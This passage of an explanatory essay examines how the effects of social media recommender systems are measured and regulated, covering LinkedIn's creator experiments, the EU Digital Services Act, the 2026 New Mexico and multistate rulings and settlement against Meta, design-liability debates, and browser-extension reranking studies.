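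These results are good for both sides by LinkedIn's own measures, and the company introduced the system across its feed. But those measures all count activity. Tu and colleagues assume that authors who find the platform valuable will post more, so they use posting as a proxy for that value. An author might also post more because a few extra likes have made her anxious for more. Nobody in the published experiments asked authors whether they were better off, or readers whether the newcomers' posts were worth their time.

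The tests on authors could also detect only fairly large effects, because each member in the sample needed a group of connections. Some of these groups overlapped, so the true effects may have been larger than the reported ones. A "neutral" result for readers meant only that no change was statistically significant.

Researchers are still working on better ways to test how a recommender affects both viewers and creators. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a social network where an earlier method of mixing two rankings put creators in biased positions, which made the results hard to interpret. An operator can also isolate a tenth of its viewers with a tenth of its creators and give them a separate recommender. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) calculates how much engagement is lost as a result. Each viewer has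 only a tenth of the usual items to choose from, so the best one available is usually worse, and engagement falls even if the ranking method is the same. In the paper's model, the average creator loses engagement in the same proportion as the average viewer. An operator that compared the isolated group with the rest of the platform could therefore blame a new ranking for a loss caused by the experiment.

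Combined evaluation is also difficult because short tests can miss long-term effects. YouTube Music has tested ways of showing listeners more new releases on its home page, and *Breaking the Loop* (2026) reports gains for new releases over two weeks. Two weeks is too short to learn whether listeners develop wider tastes or stay with the service longer, and according to the paper, the gains could later shrink or grow.

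LinkedIn's published figures also leave out the authors whose posts moved down when newcomers' posts moved up. The comparison of retained creators does not show who lost readers or how many they lost. A popular author may never notice the loss, but an author with a modest audience, whose expected reactions were just high enough for her to lose priority, might stop posting.

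## Criteria set and checked from outside the company

LinkedIn designed its new ranking, measured the results, decided which of them to publish and concluded that the system had succeeded. The case for outside judges is that an operator in this position chooses the measures, holds the data and gains from a favourable verdict. It can mislead people without lying. Suppose a ranking change does nothing for users, and the operator checks ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is

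$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

An operator that publishes only the good result will report a true number and give a false impression.

New Mexico's First Judicial District Court (2026) examined one such choice of measure in the state's lawsuit against Meta. In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, the court found that Meta's reports on the prevalence of rule-breaking content did not adequately inform the public of the risks to young users. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that the reports assess how well Meta complies with its own ability to detect problems, rather than how common the problems are. The reports were also hard to find, since Meta's home page had no direct link to the section of its website that holds them.

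Another expert, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, testified that Meta could rank posts for goals other than engagement. For example, it could ask users more often what they value, or measure value over a longer period than its usual short experiments do.

The main objection to outside criteria is that outsiders lack context and may impose standards that users don't share. For example, most users turned like counts back on when Instagram hid them by default, yet the New Mexico court ordered Meta to hide them from teenagers unless a parent agrees to show them. The court may be right about what is good for teenagers, but it can't claim that Instagram's users asked for this change.

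This reply is stronger against outsiders choosing the goals than against outsiders checking the results. Someone who has no idea why teenagers like Instagram can still find out whether a survey left out the people who quit halfway through. In a sensible division of labour, the goals would come largely from users, the operator would explain its data, and someone the operator can't overrule would check the results.

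### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives part of this work to outsiders. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first duty in the table also applies to smaller platforms, though not to the smallest companies.

| Duty | What the platform must do | What the law leaves to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Article 27) | Explain the main criteria behind its recommendations, and why some count for more than others | Whether to publish the exact weights |
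| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Examine at least once a year how its systems, including recommenders, may harm minors, mental wellbeing, elections and other interests | The first judgment of how serious each risk is |
| Mitigation (Article 35) | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | Which measures to try first |
| Audit (Article 37) | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year | The choice of auditor |
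| Alternative feed (Article 38) | Offer at least one version of each recommender that is not based on profiling | Which version is the default |
| Data access (Article 40) | Give approved researchers data for studying these risks | Little, since a national regulator approves the researchers |

Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone's interests, behaviour or other traits. A list of the newest posts or of the country's most-watched videos would satisfy Article 38. Neither is necessarily good for users, and Facebook's chronological feed showed people a larger share of content from untrustworthy sources than its personalized feed did. The article lets people leave a personalized feed, but most will probably never do so, because few people change a default.

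The audit has some force despite how it is funded. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it won't. It must also publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information.

The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also reject a platform's assessment of itself. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender. According to the Commission, TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time minors spent on the app at night. It also said TikTok's screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. TikTok can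 respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

By this standard, a platform fails if it doesn't properly look for serious risks or do enough about them. The Commission doesn't have to show that the average user would be better off without TikTok. That makes the law easier to enforce, but a platform that manages its risks well could pass even if most of its users get very little benefit from it.

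### Two American verdicts in March 2026

In the United States, juries reached verdicts against Meta on two consecutive days, and they judged different kinds of failure.

On 24 March, the jury in New Mexico found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, which concerns what a company tells people about its product. The judge had told jurors to count violations by deciding how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform because they were not properly informed of its risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. The jury counted 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for a total of $375 million.

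Under this instruction, use of the platform counted against Meta. People's choice to use a product is poor evidence that they value it if they didn't know the risks. The relevant alternative was the same app with honest information, so the jury didn't have to decide whether teenagers would have been better off without Instagram. A company can fail by this standard even if its product does most people good.

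The next day, a California jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman by designing addictive products. It awarded $6 million, according to Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). On 9 June, the judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost reports in *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

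A verdict about one person can't tell us how many others the design has harmed.

### The New Mexico order and its polluting factory

After the jury's verdict, the New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, held a second trial without a jury. On 6 August 2026 he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. The order puts this money into a fund to repair damage, although Huamani and Schuettler (2026) call it a fine in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Of the total, $420 million is for treating young people, $90 million is for screening, and the rest is for prevention, referrals and administration.

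The question this time was whether Meta had created a public nuisance, which New Mexico's courts define as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory to argue that a court may stop the pollution but not close the factory. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against the company, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution.

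This standard covers people whom user surveys miss. An assistant principal testified that Instagram had made bullying and fighting among students worse, and a former principal said that reporting problems to Instagram took up a disproportionate amount of her school day. Other witnesses said that the police and health services lacked the resources to keep up with their cases. The court also found that Meta's platforms provide a valuable service to many people in New Mexico, but a service can be valuable and still cause harm.

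Meta pointed out that other companies and other causes affect teenagers' mental health. The court agreed but held that Meta only had to be a substantial cause. It reduced the fund to allow for the other companies' share. A survey in evidence found that 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram. But the educators who testified named Instagram as the largest source of trouble in schools.

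An evaluator should treat the evidence on cause most carefully. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of all those with a mental health concern, which implies that nearly half of the age group had at least one, so the definition must be broad. The estimate also covers all social media, and it comes partly from a survey, where Ward could adjust only for the other influences recorded. Meta's experts said that scientific studies had not definitively established that social media causes such harm. The judge found their analysis too restrictive and relied on the evidence as a whole, including clinicians' testimony and Meta's own documents. That may be a reasonable way to decide a lawsuit, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of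 Instagram's effect on children's mental health.

The order requires several changes for users under 18 in New Mexico, for five years:

- Meta must stop most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. every day, and during school hours in term time.
- It must hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them.
- It must limit each teenager to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram.

A limit of 90 hours a month is three hours a day, which many teenagers would never reach, but it would affect the heaviest users. Among New Mexico's teenagers, the top 1% by time spent on Facebook used it for at least 290 minutes a day, or about 145 hours a month.

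The judge refused to change the ranking itself. He called the state's proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and thought they would probably violate free speech protections. He also refused to appoint a child safety monitor. In his version of the factory comparison, the state's monitor would have chosen which pollutants to test for, set the acceptable levels and perhaps told the factory to make something else.

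The state could answer his criticism of vagueness. A request that Meta "prioritize wellbeing" has no measure, threshold or period. The state could instead ask that the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who report an unwanted sexual advance in the past week, measured with the wording of Meta's 2021 survey, fall from 13% to 6% within two years. A court might still refuse to order this, but it would be clear what counted as failure.

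The order's one numerical target requires Meta to improve its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% by the end of the five years. Meta reports the figures, and the target applies only to its detection software, so the rate could rise while the amount of abuse stays the same.

Meta said it would appeal. Huamani and Schuettler report that the company has no deadline for introducing the measures. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The two penalties total $942 million, which is about six days of Meta's profit at its 2025 rate of about $60 billion a year, as reported by Ortutay and Yu (2026) in *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*.

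### What Meta agreed with the states

Twenty days after the New Mexico order, Meta settled the case in Oakland, where jurors had been hearing about the low uptake of Take a Break. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the total at up to $17.1 billion. Meta is guaranteed to pay $12 billion, and about $5 billion more depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments.

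The main terms for users under 18 appear below, with what the states would learn if Meta complied.

| Term | What compliance would show |
|---|---|
| A default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift | That teenagers spend less time on Meta's apps, but not what they do instead |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it | That they are off Meta's apps at night, but not that they are asleep |
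| Hidden like counts, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | That the features are gone, but not that teenagers compare themselves with others less |
| An option to switch to a feed that is not personalized | That the option exists, but not that anyone uses it or prefers it |
| Software that separates children under 13, teenagers and adults with a required accuracy | How well Meta identifies age |
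| An independent auditor | Whether Meta has carried out the other terms |

Most of the terms restrict features, but the age requirement sets a standard for the results of Meta's software. None of the reported terms sets a target for sleep, bullying, unwanted advances or how teenagers feel about the time they spend.

Restricting features can still be reasonable. A state can check within minutes whether Instagram opens at 2 a.m., while it may take years to learn whether a teenager's life has improved. Regulators require seat belts without measuring every driver's safety. But they have crash data showing that seat belts work, and there is much less evidence for a two-hour limit.

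The limits may also push teenagers to other apps. Adults who left Instagram in the 2020 experiment spent all of the freed time on their phones. A teenager who switches to TikTok when Instagram closes at midnight will be just as tired, even if Meta has complied fully. The payments that depend on rivals therefore matter for more than the money. If the rivals accept equivalent obligations, Meta must lengthen the night block and tighten the daily limit, and the states receive more, which gives them a reason to pursue the other companies. Joint limits might also ease the fear of missing out that kept students on TikTok, since a teenager misses less when her friends are offline too.

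The settlement payments give Meta little reason to serve teenagers better. Meta will pay the $17 billion over ten years, according to *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026). That is about $1.7 billion a year, while Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Associated Press, 2026). More importantly, none of the reported payments depends on how well teenagers do, so Meta would pay the same whether or not a manager launched a more gripping version of Reels.

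The part of the settlement that comes closest to outside judgment is the auditor, whom Meta and a committee of attorneys general must choose together. The auditor can see raw data and internal messages, question staff and report concerns directly to the committee. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. EPIC, a privacy group, says the audits will continue for five years.

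Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social media, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents will have to trust the attorneys general instead of Meta. That is an improvement, since the attorneys general don't earn money from teenagers' attention. But they negotiated the settlement and have a reason to present it as a success. European law, by contrast, requires platforms to publish edited versions of their audits.

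It is too early to say how well Meta has carried out the terms. The judge signed the agreement on 26 August. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that it took effect the next day and gave Meta six months to make the product changes, so that deadline falls in late February 2027. Meta has a full year for the age-checking system. The months before the changes are the best time to survey teenagers about sleep, bullying and unwanted contact, because without a baseline even an auditor with full access will struggle to show whether the new limits helped.

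### Does liability for design punish speech?

Critics of the verdicts say courts can't separate the design of a feed from the speech in it. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. The First Amendment also protects platforms by limiting the government's power over speech, including editorial decisions.

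In Techdirt, Mike Masnick asks readers to imagine an Instagram where every post is a video of paint drying. It has the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but nobody becomes addicted. He concludes that the content does the harm, so punishing the design is a way to punish speech. He also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who argues that how a service presents other people's posts is a publisher's editorial decision. Every forum has to sort its posts, and a small one could not survive many lawsuits over how it does so.

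The New Mexico Department of Justice replies that it deliberately sued Meta over the company's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products, not as a publisher. The court agreed. Among other cases, it cited one in which an appeals court let a claim proceed against Snapchat over two features Snap had built itself: a "Speed Filter" and a reward system that allegedly encouraged dangerous behaviour.

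The paint-drying example shows that design needs content to cause this kind of harm, but not that design contributes nothing. A staircase without a handrail hurts nobody until people use it, but the builder is still responsible for the missing rail. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, autoplay made the user worse off even though the videos were no worse than before.

An experiment can separate the effects of some features from the effects of content. Suppose two groups of teenagers have the same feed, but only one receives notifications after 10 p.m. If that group sleeps less, the notifications are responsible. Ranking is harder to separate from content, because a new ranking changes which posts people see. Masnick's objection is therefore weak against rules on notifications but much stronger against rules on ranking.

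The New Mexico judge made nearly the same distinction. He restricted notifications and like counts, which he considered least connected with content, but not autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations. He also worried that limiting those last three features would make it harder for Meta to compete if its rivals could keep using them.

In one of the cases he cited, an appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the platform's own expression, so Section 230, which covers other people's content, did not protect them. That reasoning helps people sue over a ranking, but it can also make it harder for a state to change one, because the First Amendment may give stronger protection to a platform's own expression.

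Meta itself made the First Amendment argument when it challenged a California law that restricts personalized feeds (Meta, 2025). In the settlement, it nevertheless agreed to offer teenagers a feed without personalization. The two positions are consistent, since a company can agree to do what it thinks the government can't force it to do. But as Jackson reports, some observers object that the states won concessions that a law or court order could not have imposed. If they are right, the terms bind Meta because it accepted them, and TikTok could refuse the same terms and win in court.

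Rules about measurement avoid some of this trouble. A company required to survey teenagers every year and publish the results would still control its own ranking, though Meta might also object to being forced to publish.

### Reordering feeds in the browser

Outsiders can sometimes test a ranking without relying on a law or the operator's permission. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how to do this with a browser extension, a small program that can change the web pages a person visits.

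1. A volunteer installs the extension and opens a site such as X.
2. The extension intercepts the posts that the site sends, before they appear on the screen.
3. A model gives each post a new score, for example for hostility.
4. The extension puts the posts in a new order and shows them on the ordinary page.
5. It can also insert short survey questions into the feed.

Researchers can run their own A/B test by randomly assigning volunteers to see their feeds in different orders. The researchers, not the platform, choose the goal, the measure and the comparison, and they can publish whatever they find. Because the volunteers still see real posts from their own feeds, the test is more realistic than an imitation social network in a laboratory.

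Piccardi and colleagues used this method on X with 1,256 people for ten days before the 2024 presidential election. Their software picked out political posts, and a version of the language model GPT scored each one for anti-democratic content. Some participants got a feed with the anti-democratic posts moved down, others got one with them moved up, and a control group kept X's own order.

| Feed | Feelings about the other political side | Emotions |
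|---|---|---|
| Fewer anti-democratic posts | Less hostile | Less anger and sadness for a time |
| More anti-democratic posts | More hostile | More negative |

These differences are relative to the control group. The experiment is strong evidence that ranking itself affects people, because random assignment rules out angrier people choosing angrier feeds as the explanation. It also answers part of the reply about context, because the researchers could compare the results of X's algorithm with those of another ranking even though they couldn't see inside the algorithm.

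An operator would also ask how such a change affects engagement. Extensions can help answer this by counting how many posts each person reads. If participants felt better and read just as much, the operator would have little reason to refuse the change. If they felt better but read less, the size of the drop would show how much the two goals conflict. Ten days is too short to settle the question, however, because the effects of a ranking change on use build up slowly.

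The method works better for moving posts down than for moving them up, because an extension usually sees only the posts that X has chosen. If the algorithm has filled the feed with posts that provoke replies, the researchers can put the calmest of them first, but they can't show the calmer ones that X left out. They can insert posts from elsewhere, but this takes more work and the posts may look out of place. A test that finds little benefit from reordering may therefore underestimate what the company could achieve with all the candidate posts.

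An extension, like an ordinary A/B test on users, changes the feeds of scattered people, so it can't show whether authors would write differently under another ranking. To learn that, researchers would need X to change the feeds of whole groups of connected users at once.
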